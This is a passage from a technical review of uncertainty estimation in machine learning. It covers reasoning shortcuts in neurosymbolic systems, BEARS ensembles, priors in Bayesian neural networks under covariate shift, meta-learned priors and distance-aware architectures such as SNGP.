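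Whether a rule is enough therefore depends on how many readings survive. Let $\alpha$ be a possible reading, which turns the true concepts $g$ into the learned ones, and let $\beta$ be the function that applies the rule. In the simplest case, where each picture determines its concepts and the concepts determine the answer, the number of shortcuts is

$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\bigr] - 1.$$

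The subtraction removes the correct reading, leaving 3 − 1 = 2 shortcuts for the digits. This formula counts only shortcuts that always read the same concepts in the same way, but for DeepProbLog, any other perfect solution is a mixture of the readings counted here. If the count is zero, a system that fits unlimited data perfectly has learned the right concepts, according to a theorem in the review. The theorem covers only inputs like those in training, and a digit in unfamiliar handwriting still has to pass through an ordinary neural network.

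Three things can reduce the count to zero. The first is a more informative rule. If the answer is $2c_1 + c_2$ for two yes-or-no concepts, each answer has only one explanation. If the answer is "$c_1$ or $c_2$", a "yes" has three explanations.

More varied combinations in the training data can also help. Adding the sum 2 + 2 = 4 to the digit example would eliminate both shortcuts, because the model would have to read 2 as 2, which would determine the values of 3 and 4. Adding more pictures of the original four sums would not eliminate either shortcut, however many were added.

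The extractor's architecture also affects whether systems learn shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues (2023) trained systems on every possible pair of digits, and between 83% and 100% of those that fitted the data well still learned a shortcut. An extractor that looks at both digits together can report 4 + 5 as 3 + 6. When the extractor had to process each digit separately, none of the systems learned a shortcut. If the same network reads each digit separately, 7 + 7 = 14 leaves only one possible value for a 7.

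Separate processing doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose the answer is whether two binary digits differ. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 is always right, even after training on all four combinations. In another test, the researchers gave the systems only 16 of the 100 pairs of decimal digits, never mixing odd with even. The semantic loss then scored 99.3 out of 100 for the sums and 0.2 for the digits, despite separate processing. (These are F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false identifications.)

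### Finding and removing shortcuts

Accuracy on familiar data can't reveal a shortcut, but an engineer can look for one before training. A 2024 tool, countrss, turns counting shortcuts into a logic problem and estimates the number of solutions. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the rule and data as a system of constraints, and traces shortcuts to symmetries in it, such as two concepts that can trade places without changing any answer. The review describes the resulting check for whether the constraints allow only the intended reading, and warns that ruling out swaps of two concept values is not enough. In the digit example, no swap of two digits fits all four sums, but two more complicated misreadings do. These checks require the designer to know the concepts and which combinations occur in training.

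Training on a second task can then remove the shortcuts. If the system also has to give the product of the digits, shortcut A wrongly gives 9 for 2 × 4, and shortcut B wrongly gives 4 for 2 × 3. In a similar experiment by Marconato and colleagues (2023), DeepProbLog's concept score was 0 after training on sums, 38 after training on products and 99.8 after training on both.

Another remedy makes the system redraw the picture from its concepts. This should exclude shortcut A, which reads both 2 and 4 as 3, because the concept 3 wouldn't specify which of the two digits to draw. But it can't exclude a misreading that gives every digit its own wrong value. On the odd-and-even test, redrawing alone left the concept scores of all three methods near zero.

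Labels for the concepts address the problem most directly, and a few may be enough. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) compares each input with labelled examples, called prototypes. With one labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's concept score on an odd-and-even digit task rose from 4% to 96%. This works best when examples of the same concept look alike, as digits do. According to the review, neither prototypes nor ordinary concept labels removed all the shortcuts on the BDD-OIA driving scenes. Concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score on these scenes from 39 to 61 but reduced its driving-decision score from 71 to 68.

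It is less clear how much the choice of logic layer matters. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) encode rules and constraints in a single matrix and conclude that how a rule is coupled to the network is critical. But the review argues that a different neuro-symbolic architecture can't avoid shortcuts by itself. Both can be right, because if three readings fit the data equally well, the coupling may influence which one the network learns even though the data don't show which is correct.

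### Confidence in concepts the data never determined

A system that can't determine which reading is correct should be uncertain about it. This is epistemic uncertainty, because a few different sums would resolve it. But in the four-sum example, DeepProbLog usually settles on one reading with high confidence. On familiar pairs, its ECE is 0.69 for the digits but only 0.02 for the sums, so an engineer who checked only the calibration of the sums would find nothing wrong. On new pairs, the ECE for the sums rises to 0.92.

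An honest system would give each of the three readings a probability of 1/3. For 2 + 3, it would give (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1) equal probability, but it would still give the sum 5 a probability of 1, since all three pairs add up to 5. For 3 + 4, it would give the sums 7, 5 and 3 a probability of 1/3 each.

Most concept extractors can't express this belief, because they assign probabilities to each concept independently. If the first digit is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4, and the second is independently equally likely to be 3, 2 or 1, only three of the nine combinations add up to 5. The system's confidence in a correct training answer would fall from 1 to 1/3. Training penalises this heavily, so it pushes the extractor towards a single reading. The review cites a general proof by Emile van Krieken and colleagues that, with most logic layers, the independence assumption prevents extractors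 from representing this kind of uncertainty.

### BEARS

BEARS gets around the problem with an ensemble. Each member can commit to one reading, and the average of the members represents the uncertainty among readings. In an ordinary deep ensemble, the members may all learn the same shortcut, so BEARS trains them one after another and rewards each new one for differing from the earlier ones. Member $t$ maximizes

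$$\log p_t(y \mid x) + \gamma_1\, \text{KL}\Bigl(p_t(c \mid x)\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} p_j(c \mid x)\Bigr) + \gamma_2\, H\bigl(p_t(c \mid x)\bigr).$$

The first term rewards correct answers. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the member's probability distribution over the concepts is from the ensemble's average. The third is the entropy of the member's distribution, which is higher when the distribution is more spread out. BEARS doesn't require concept labels.

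Marconato and colleagues (2024) tested it on the four-sum example. These are the ECE values:

| Method | Sums, familiar pairs | Digits, familiar pairs | Sums, new pairs | Digits, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| DeepProbLog with deep ensemble | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepProbLog with BEARS | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Semantic loss | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
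| Semantic loss with BEARS | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.37 |

BEARS cuts the calibration error for the digits by about half, and by more on new pairs, while the ordinary ensemble makes only a modest difference. An ECE of 0.37 is still high, and DeepProbLog's calibration on familiar sums gets slightly worse. With the semantic loss, the sums on new pairs remain badly calibrated, probably because that network predicts the sum through a separate output, so better-calibrated digit predictions don't improve it.

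Being equally uncertain about every digit would also reduce the ECE here, so a better test is whether the system is uncertain about the right concepts. BEARS was confident about 0 and uncertain about every other digit. This is mostly right, but it should also have been confident about 1, since the training sums determine that digit.

On the BDD-OIA driving scenes, BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's average ECE across concepts from 0.84 to 0.58, compared with 0.79 for an ordinary ensemble. ECE for the concepts behind "go forward" and "stop", taken together, fell from 0.75 to 0.14. The scenes were of familiar kinds, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain in a different city or different weather.

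The reward for disagreement in BEARS needs tuning. If it is too small, the ensemble members converge on the same shortcut, and if it is too large, they may get worse at the task. Five to ten members were enough in the paper's experiments, but training time grows in proportion to the number of members. NeSyDM, a newer method by van Krieken and colleagues, trains a single model that can represent dependencies between concepts. According to the review, it matches or improves on BEARS in calibration and in concept accuracy on OOD data.

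The uncertainty also shows where concept labels would be most useful. In a task with coloured shapes, Marconato and colleagues (2024) started DeepProbLog with ten labelled red squares and let it request labels for the objects it was least sure about. With BEARS, it identified over 90% of the concepts correctly after 50 requests, while without it, accuracy levelled off at around 75%, no better than when DeepProbLog requested labels at random.

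## Priors in Bayesian neural networks

Like BEARS, a Bayesian neural network considers several explanations of the data. It gives every possible setting of its weights a probability and uses those probabilities to average the settings' predictions. How much the settings disagree on an unfamiliar input depends heavily on the prior, the probability that each setting has before any data arrive. A designer's choice of prior can build an assumption into the network, deliberately or by accident.

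### Averaging over weights

Given training data $\mathcal{D}$, Bayes' rule updates the probability of each weight setting $w$:

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\,p(w)}{\int p(\mathcal{D} \mid w')\,p(w')\,dw'}.$$

Here $p(w)$ is the prior and $p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$ is the posterior. The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the known answers. The prediction is the Bayesian model average, in which each setting of the weights counts in proportion to its posterior probability.

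Suppose there are only two settings, equally probable at first, with likelihoods of 0.03 and 0.01. Their posterior probabilities are then 0.75 and 0.25. If the first setting gives a probability of 0.9 that a new photograph shows a cat, and the second gives 0.1, the average weighted by posterior probability is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Ordinary training with weight decay keeps only the most probable setting, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution, so its prediction is 0.9.

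Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a real network. The most faithful approximation is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which moves through the space of weights roughly like a ball rolling over hilly ground and records its position at intervals. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) applied HMC to a 20-layer image network, using as much computation as more than 60 million ordinary passes through the CIFAR-10 training photographs. The paper aimed to learn how the near-exact method behaves, not to recommend it for practical use. On familiar photographs, HMC was more accurate than a deep ensemble of 50 networks and about as well calibrated.

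Variational inference takes much less computation. It usually fits a bell-shaped distribution around one good solution, where most weight settings give nearly the same predictions. On a small regression problem, Wilson and Izmailov found that deep ensembles came closer to the Bayesian average than variational inference, which was extremely overconfident between clusters of data.

### A prior that nobody chose directly

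The usual prior gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution centred on zero. The designer chooses only its spread, and has probably never examined the prior over functions that results.

The prior in a Bayesian neural network can be surprisingly good. Wilson and Izmailov cite an experiment in which passing CIFAR-10 photographs through an untrained convolutional network with random weights raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 54% to 71%. They also drew random weights for a small convolutional network and found that its outputs were more strongly correlated for two images of the same handwritten digit than for images of different digits, although the network had not been trained on any labels.

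Dorrell, Yuffa and Latham (2023), in *Meta-Learning the Inductive Bias of Simple Neural Circuits*, present a way to inspect such preferences. A second network generates labels for a set of inputs, and the network under study trains on about 30 of them and is tested on the rest. The second network then adjusts its labels to reduce the test error, with a penalty that prevents it from giving every input the same label. After many rounds, the labels show a function that the network under study generalises easily. The method recovered the expected functions for simple learners whose preferences are already known, such as straight-line functions for linear regression.

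A prior that works well on familiar inputs may still work poorly on unfamiliar ones. In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) ran a small regression test on the same network using two priors with different spreads over the weights. Both versions fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data differed greatly, so comparing the fits alone would have given no reason to prefer either prior.

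### An input that never varies

The standard Gaussian prior has a more specific weakness, which Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced to inputs that never vary in training. In the handwritten digits of MNIST, some pixels near the border are black in every image, so their value is always zero. A unit in the first layer computes

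$$z = \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_i x_i w_i + b\Bigr).$$

If $x_1$ is zero in every training image, $w_1$ always multiplies zero and has no effect on the likelihood. Write $w_{\text{rest}}$ for all the other weights. With an independent prior for $w_1$,

$$p(w_1, w_{\text{rest}} \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; \underbrace{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w_{\text{rest}})\,p(w_{\text{rest}})}_{\text{does not contain } w_1}\; p(w_1).$$

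The posterior of $w_1$ therefore equals its prior, no matter how many images the network has trained on. The MAP solution sets $w_1$ to zero, the most probable value under the prior.

The difference appears when noise makes the border pixels non-zero. Suppose 100 of them take values of typical size 3, and the prior standard deviation of each weight is 0.1, as in the paper's MNIST experiments. Each pixel then adds a random amount of typical size 0.3 to the unit's input, and together they add about $0.3 \times \sqrt{100} = 3$. Every network in the average gets a different random disturbance of this size in each first-layer unit, while the MAP network gets none from these pixels.

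The disturbances are as often positive as negative, so they cancel in the average when a model is linear in its weights, but ReLU can prevent this. Suppose the border pixels add +1 to a unit's input in half of the networks and −1 in the other half, while the rest of the image contributes 0. ReLU turns these inputs into 1 and 0, so the average output is 0.5 instead of 0.

Black pixels are the simplest case. For a more complex one, suppose a machine has two temperature sensors that always agree in training. Only the sum of their weights affects the fit, so the data determine $w_1 + w_2$, but the difference $w_1 - w_2$ keeps its prior distribution. If the sum has to be 2, the MAP solution gives each sensor a weight of 1, but the posterior also includes weights of 3 and −1, and of −1 and 3. All three networks compute 10 when both sensors read 5. If the second sensor drifts to 4, they compute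 9, 11 and 7.

Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training data. Convolutional networks can also be affected. Their filters have no weight for a particular border pixel, but a weighted sum can be constant across all the small patches to which a filter applies. The theory predicts little harm from shifting an image, since the patches stay mostly the same, but random noise changes nearly all of these constant sums.

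The researchers also tested the explanation directly. They added noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training images varied most, and the HMC and MAP networks coped about equally well. When they added noise along the 50 directions with the least variation, the MAP network was very robust but the HMC network was not.

### The cost in accuracy

The losses can be large. On CIFAR-10 photographs with a strong pixelation effect, the HMC network from the earlier study was right 44% of the time and its MAP counterpart 69%, although the HMC network was over 5 percentage points more accurate on clean photographs. These are the percentages of right answers that Izmailov and colleagues report for a small fully connected network on MNIST:

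| Test images | MAP | Variational inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| Changed scale | 77.6 | 70.5 | 69.5 |
| Changed brightness | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
| Added stripe | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |
| Edges only | 68.0 | 70.0 | 63.3 |

The method closest to the Bayesian ideal does worst on most of the altered images. Variational inference does better partly because its approximation is crude. The standard version treats the weights as independent, so in the two-sensor example it can't fix $w_1 + w_2$ while leaving $w_1 - w_2$ free, and has to narrow both. This doesn't help with a pixel that is always black, because that pixel's weight really is independent of the others. Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member is approximately a MAP solution.

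The explanation accounts for why noise hurts HMC far more than blur or a change of scale does. It doesn't account for other results in the table, where HMC did no worse than MAP on striped images and variational inference did much better than both on stripes and brightness.

It also predicts trouble with very small training sets, in which many combinations of inputs are constant by chance. With 50 training digits, MAP got 66.4% right and HMC 53.4%. With 1,000 digits, both got about 90%. This is evidence against the common view that Bayesian methods help most when data are scarce.

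### A prior that follows the inputs

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior called EmpCov, which replaces the equal spread of the first layer's weights with

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance $s^2$, the weights have prior variance $\alpha s^2 + \epsilon$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.0001$, a direction with variance 4 gets a standard deviation of about 2, and a direction that never varies gets 0.01. The weights of black pixels are then close to zero in every sample, and the two sensors have almost equal weights.

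With the EmpCov prior, HMC became competitive with deep ensembles on altered digits and photographs, and it gained most on noisy images. But it was still less accurate than MAP on photographs with reduced contrast. EmpCov alone helped little for a convolutional network on MNIST, so the researchers had to add another prior that limits the sum of each filter's weights.

EmpCov assumes that a direction in which the training inputs never varied doesn't matter. That is right for specks of noise on a digit's border, but it would be wrong for a car's rain sensor that was dry throughout training, because the network would still ignore the sensor when it rained.

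The prior also allows large weights in directions where the training data vary a lot, and these directions can be misleading. In another test, the researchers added ten pixels to the training digits that revealed the right answer, then left them out of the test digits. EmpCov allowed large weights on these pixels because they accounted for much of the variation. Accuracy was 87.0% with EmpCov, compared with 90.8% with the ordinary Gaussian prior. For a convolutional network, it was about 64% with either prior.

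### Less accurate or just less certain

A loss of accuracy would matter less if the model's confidence fell with it. With the black pixels, there is good reason for confidence to fall, because the data contain no information about their weights. The averaged networks disagree, and their disagreement is epistemic uncertainty in the strict sense.

Izmailov and colleagues object that people can still easily recognise the altered images, so a good method shouldn't be very uncertain about them. This is a fair criticism of the prior. People know that specks on the border don't change a digit, but under an independent Gaussian prior on every weight, border pixels may matter as much as any others. Given that prior, Bayes' rule correctly leaves the answer uncertain.

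On damaged CIFAR-10 photographs, the HMC networks had a lower ECE than MAP on average, and they were often better calibrated even where they were less accurate. With the strongest pixelation and one kind of noise, they were both less accurate and worse calibrated than MAP. Deep ensembles were much better calibrated than standard HMC when the damage was severe, and EmpCov was the only version of HMC that consistently matched the ensembles.

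*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* found that HMC, the near-exact Bayesian method, was the least accurate method on damaged photographs but slightly better than a deep ensemble at detecting photographs of the wrong kind. The detection test used the confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10 to pick out photographs from two other collections. The score is the chance that an unfamiliar photograph gets lower confidence than a familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. On CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of different things, HMC scored 0.857 and the ensemble 0.853. On photographs of house numbers, HMC scored 0.881 and the ensemble 0.853. The best purpose-built detector scored 0.882 on CIFAR-100 and 0.991 on house numbers.

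### Why exact inference need not detect unfamiliar inputs

D'Angelo and Henning argue that even exact Bayesian inference does not guarantee that uncertainty rises away from the data. Many researchers have assumed that it must, and that failures are due to poor approximations. As a counterexample, suppose a model allows only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ everywhere, and the data come from $g$. A few examples near zero are enough to rule out $h$, so the model becomes certain of $g$ everywhere, even far from the examples.

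Their main argument uses infinitely wide networks, for which exact inference is possible. With suitably scaled random weights, the function-space prior of such a network is a Gaussian process, a distribution in which the function's values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel $k(x, x')$ determines how strongly the values at $x$ and $x'$ vary together, and the kernel depends on the activation function. After one noise-free measurement at $x_1$, the remaining variance at $x$ is

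$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{k(x_1,x_1)}.$$

We compare two kernels at $x_1 = 1$. The RBF kernel, $e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, depends only on the distance between the inputs. The kernel of a network with one layer of ReLU units and no offsets is, up to a constant, $xx'$ for inputs on the same side of zero and 0 for inputs on opposite sides.

| Input $x$ | Variance, RBF kernel | Variance, ReLU kernel |
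|---|---|---|
| 1 (measured) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.98 | 1 |
| −10 | 1.00 | 100 |

With the RBF kernel, uncertainty is low only near the measurement. But the ReLU network has no uncertainty at $x = 10$, because without offsets its function is a straight line from the origin and a single measurement fixes the slope. Offsets and noise make the effect less extreme. D'Angelo and Henning studied a more realistic ReLU network and found that the prior variance still changed across inputs, with no clear relation between the kernel and distance.

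They then used HMC on networks of ordinary width in a two-dimensional problem and found similar patterns of uncertainty. In another test, an infinitely wide ReLU network learned to separate pairs of handwritten digits. They compared the most uncertain familiar digit with the least uncertain photograph of clothing, and the digit's uncertainty was much higher. This proves that the two groups overlap, but not that detection fails on average. They claim only that Bayesian inference doesn't ensure good detection, and the HMC scores of 0.857 and 0.881 are consistent with that.

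A designer can also choose an architecture with a better kernel. Networks with cosine activations have a kernel close to the RBF kernel. Networks made of bumps around random centres do too, but only near the origin, where most of the centres are. Further out the bumps disappear, so the uncertainty shrinks. The designer can instead use a Gaussian process as the output layer of an ordinary network.

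### Choosing functions instead of weights

If the function-space prior determines behaviour far from the data, it makes sense to choose that prior directly. The designer can start with a Gaussian process that has the desired properties and adjust the distribution of the weights until functions sampled from the network resemble functions sampled from that process. One such method, the ridgelet prior, can in theory match the process as closely as desired.

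D'Angelo and Henning point out, however, that the designer has to list the inputs at which the network's random functions should match the Gaussian process. In their example, a 3,000-unit network's functions matched the process only within the chosen range. A designer who wants high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs therefore has to say in advance where those inputs will be.

Their other example shows how a good function prior can help. They fitted data from a repeating pattern with two Gaussian processes, one with the RBF kernel and one that allows only periodic functions. The squared error on held-out data was 0.029 ± 0.016 for the RBF kernel and 0.014 ± 0.008 for the periodic one, so the reported ranges overlap. But the periodic model's uncertainty stayed low far outside the data, so it no longer indicated which inputs were unfamiliar.

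D'Angelo and Henning present this as a trade-off between generalisation and OOD detection. They are right about detection, but whether the model's uncertainty is honest depends on whether the pattern really repeats. If it does, confident predictions a hundred cycles away from the training data are justified, just as it is justified for a symmetric network to be as confident on a rotated molecule as on the original. If the pattern changes, the model's predictions will be wrong but still confident.

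They also suggest a practical check. Nobody can test a model on every kind of unfamiliar input, but an engineer can generate inputs on which the model is certain and see whether they look like the training data. If many don't, low uncertainty is not a reliable sign that an input is familiar.

### Noise contrastive priors

Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, express the wish for uncertainty through artificial examples. For each training input $x$, they add random noise to get a nearby input $\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon$. At $\tilde{x}$ they specify a wide distribution for the answer. Training then minimizes

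$$-\log p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) + \gamma\, \text{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{prior}}(\tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x}) \,\big\|\, p_{\text{model}}(\tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x})\bigr),$$

averaged over the examples. The second term penalizes a model whose distribution at $\tilde{x}$ differs from the wide one. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1 and the model reports 0.1 around the same mean, the penalty is about 47 times $\gamma$, while a model that also reports 1 pays nothing. In the Bayesian version, the penalty applies only to epistemic uncertainty, so the model can't satisfy it by claiming that the data are noisy.

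Because the wide distribution is centred on the known answer for the original input, training raises the model's uncertainty at $\tilde{x}$ without pulling its prediction away from the nearby data. Under the Gaussian weight prior, by contrast, unfamiliar inputs can make the predictions themselves worse.

The noisy inputs lie only around the edge of the data, and the method relies on the hypothesis that uncertainty raised there will spread outwards. Hafner and colleagues tested the method on a rising wave with measurements available in only two bands. Each model started with ten measurements, then repeatedly added the one expected to be most informative. Over 20 repetitions, the networks with the new prior had lower errors outside the bands than an ordinary Bayesian network, which did better than a network with no weight uncertainty. The ranking was the same on a score that also accounts for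 the stated uncertainty.

Segonne and colleagues used a similar idea when they generated artificial inputs for predicted variance. In both methods, the designer has to choose how far the artificial inputs should lie from the training data, and a photograph can be unfamiliar in ways that adding noise to its pixels will never produce.

### Priors from earlier tasks

Instead of inventing a prior, a designer can take it from an earlier task. In the method of Schnaus, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Expressive Priors for Generalization and Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, the network first trains on a large dataset, starting from the usual Gaussian prior, and arrives at weights $\theta_0$. The researchers then measure how sharply the loss rises around $\theta_0$ in each direction, which gives a matrix $F_0$. Together, $\theta_0$ and $F_0$ define a Gaussian posterior that is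 narrow where the data determined the weights well and wide elsewhere. For the next task, this posterior becomes the prior, and training adds the penalty

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_0)^{\top}(F_0 + \gamma I)(\theta - \theta_0).$$

Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and each weight is treated separately. If the first task determined a weight well, with an entry of 99 in $F_0$, moving it by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.5. If the first task gave no information about a weight, the entry is 0 and the same move adds a penalty of only 0.005. After the second task, its matrix $F_1$ is added to $F_0$, and the new posterior can serve as the prior for a third task.

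For a large network these matrices would be too big to store, so the method approximates each layer's part by a product of two small matrices. It also adjusts the width of the distributions by minimizing an upper limit on the expected error.

In experiments on image networks, Schnaus and colleagues obtained error limits below the worst possible error, so the guarantees were informative. They also report considerable improvements over popular methods when a network had only a few examples of each new class. The guarantees apply to test inputs that resemble the new task's data, so they do not extend to unfamiliar inputs.

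With this penalty, the earlier data help with a new kind of variation only if they already contained it. For example, if the border pixels were black in the earlier images too, the entries in $F_0$ for their weights are zero, and those weights keep the original wide prior.

### Priors taught through artificial tasks

A prior can also be a program that generates artificial problems. Prior-fitted networks such as TabPFN train on a very large number of them. For each problem, the program draws a random rule, uses it to produce a small dataset and hides some of the answers. The network has to predict the hidden answers from the remaining examples. Because the rule changes each time, the network has to learn how to infer a rule from examples.

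Suppose the program generates coins whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Among the artificial datasets that start with three heads, the fourth throw is heads 80% of the time, so a network that minimizes its log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct outcome) should learn to output 0.8. This is the Bayesian model average under this prior, and the network computes it in one pass, without sampling any weights.

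The designer can build the prior from anything a program can generate, which allows much more choice than a distribution over weights. But the network learns to approximate the average only for datasets like the artificial ones it was trained on. On a dataset the program would almost never produce, it extrapolates from its training data like an ordinary network.

Meta-learning can store a similar prior in the weights from which training starts. The procedure searches for initial weights $\theta$ and step sizes $\alpha$ such that one small step of training on a new task,

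$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \odot \nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta),$$

already gives a low error on other examples from that task. (The symbol $\odot$ means that every weight has its own step size.) A single step can't take the weights very far, so the starting point acts much like the centre of a prior. R. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths used meta-learning to distil a Bayesian prior for language into a neural network, which could then learn linguistic patterns from a few examples. In earlier work by McCoy and others, a network with meta-learned initial weights needed 100 examples to learn a new linguistic rule, compared with about 20,000 for the same architecture with random ones.

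In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), including McCoy and Griffiths, asked whether such a prior can make the architecture irrelevant. They meta-trained 430 small models of four types, including Transformers and convolutional networks. The prior made the architecture nearly irrelevant on tasks like those in meta-training. When the models had to learn a simple concept from five examples, accuracy ranged from 64% to 73% with random initial weights and 200 training steps, and from 82% to 86% with meta-learned weights and a single step.

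The picture was very different far from the meta-training tasks. In one experiment, the models had to predict the remainder when a number is divided by $m$. Meta-training used values of $m$ from 1 to 20, and the test used values from 21 to 40. These are the mean squared errors after one training step on 100 examples, with the numbers presented as images:

| Architecture | $m$ from 1 to 20, meta-learned weights | $m$ from 21 to 40, meta-learned weights | $m$ from 21 to 40, random weights |
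|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.09 | 53.9 | 45.2 |
| Convolutional | 0.13 | 55.0 | 43.2 |
| LSTM | 0.04 | 92.2 | 50.9 |
| Transformer | 0.16 | 84.4 | 47.9 |

Always answering with the average remainder would give an error of about 80, and two of the four architectures did worse than that. All four would have done better with random initial weights. The 100 examples covered every number from 0 to 99, so lack of data was not the cause. Bencomo and colleagues plotted the answers of one LSTM that had only 20 examples. Its curves resembled those for the smaller values of $m$, even though the examples clearly pointed to a different value. Its learned prior was too strong and too narrow for the new tasks. The models had just one step to correct their priors, so the test doesn't show how they would do after longer training.

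Values of $m$ between familiar ones were much easier. After meta-training on odd values, errors on even values were mostly between 1 and 2. So the initial weights did hold a useful prior, but only for problems close to the ones used in meta-training.

Architecture made a difference again when the meta-training tasks lacked variety. In a test on handwritten characters, the models had to tell 20 new characters apart after five examples of each. Replacing the full set of 30 training alphabets with 12 ancient ones reduced the Transformer's accuracy from 90% to 55%, but the convolutional network's only from 95% to 90%. The convolutional network already treats a stroke the same way wherever it appears, so it didn't have to learn this from the alphabets. The experiments measured only accuracy and error, so they don't show whether any of the models became less confident on the tasks they failed.

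## Architectures that keep track of distance from the training data

Bayesian averaging does not by itself make a network less certain as inputs move away from its training data. Some designers therefore build this behaviour into the architecture of a single network, which needs to be run only once. The assumption, as Fortuin, Collier and colleagues (2021) explain in *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness*, is that training examples carry a lot of information about nearby inputs and very little about distant ones, so a model's uncertainty should shrink near the data and stay high elsewhere.

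### The argument from the worst case

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) derives the assumption from a game between the model and nature. The model states a probability for each answer, and nature then picks the truth. The training data limit what nature can pick on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones, where the model should minimize its worst possible loss.

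Take a yes-or-no question and the Brier score. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the answer is yes and 0.81 if it is no, so a hostile nature picks no. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way, and every other forecast has a worse worst case. With $K$ classes, the safest forecast gives each a probability of $1/K$. The best strategy over all inputs is then

$$p(y \mid x) = p_{\text{familiar}}(y \mid x)\,P(x \text{ is familiar}) + \frac{1}{K}\,P(x \text{ is unfamiliar}).$$

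Suppose a classifier with ten classes would give "cat" a probability of 0.95 if a photograph were familiar and 0.1, a uniform guess, if it were not. If there is a 60% chance that the photograph is familiar, the classifier should report a probability of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.61 for "cat".

The formula requires an estimate of how likely an input is to be familiar, and distance from the training data is an obvious basis for one. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) go further in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, calling distance awareness a necessary condition for good uncertainty. They define it as uncertainty that rises with the average distance to the training examples. The average is an odd choice because it can make an empty region count as no less familiar than the data. If half the examples lie at −10 and half at 10, every point from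 −10 to 10 has an average distance of 10. The Gaussian process that both papers hold up as a model doesn't have this problem, because its uncertainty depends mainly on whether there are examples nearby.

Assuming the worst case is also severe, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. If a classifier that knows trucks but not pickup trucks receives a picture of a pickup, "truck" is a better answer than equal probabilities for every class. Similarly, rotating a molecule is known to leave its energy unchanged, so a model has no reason to become uncertain about the energy. The worst-case argument is too cautious unless the designer knows nothing about the rule outside the training data.

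### Feature collapse

An ordinary classifier's hidden layers turn an input $x$ into a list of features $h(x)$, and its output layer turns those features into scores. The scores depend on how far the features are from the boundary between classes, so they can be high even far from any training example.

Replacing the output layer doesn't solve the problem if the hidden layers have already discarded the relevant information. Suppose the machine that sorts apples from pears uses only how elongated a fruit is, which is enough for its task. A mango with the proportions of a pear then gets the same features as a pear, so no output layer can distinguish them. When a network maps unfamiliar inputs onto the features of familiar ones like this, it is called feature collapse.

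However, some collapse is desirable. A network that is invariant to rotation gives a rotated photograph the same features as the original, although their pixels may differ greatly. A method that prevents all collapse would also rule out exact invariance, so the designer has to decide which differences between inputs the features should keep.

### How SNGP works

The method that Liu and colleagues propose is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, or SNGP. It makes two changes to a residual network, a common design in which each layer adds a correction to its input:

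$$h_l(x) = x + g_l(x).$$

The first change limits these corrections. Suppose that for any two inputs a distance $d$ apart, the corrections differ by at most $\alpha d$, with $\alpha$ below 1. After the layer, the distance between them is at least $(1-\alpha)d$ and at most $(1+\alpha)d$. Over $n$ such layers,

$$(1-\alpha)^n\,\lVert x - x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert \;\le\; (1+\alpha)^n\,\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

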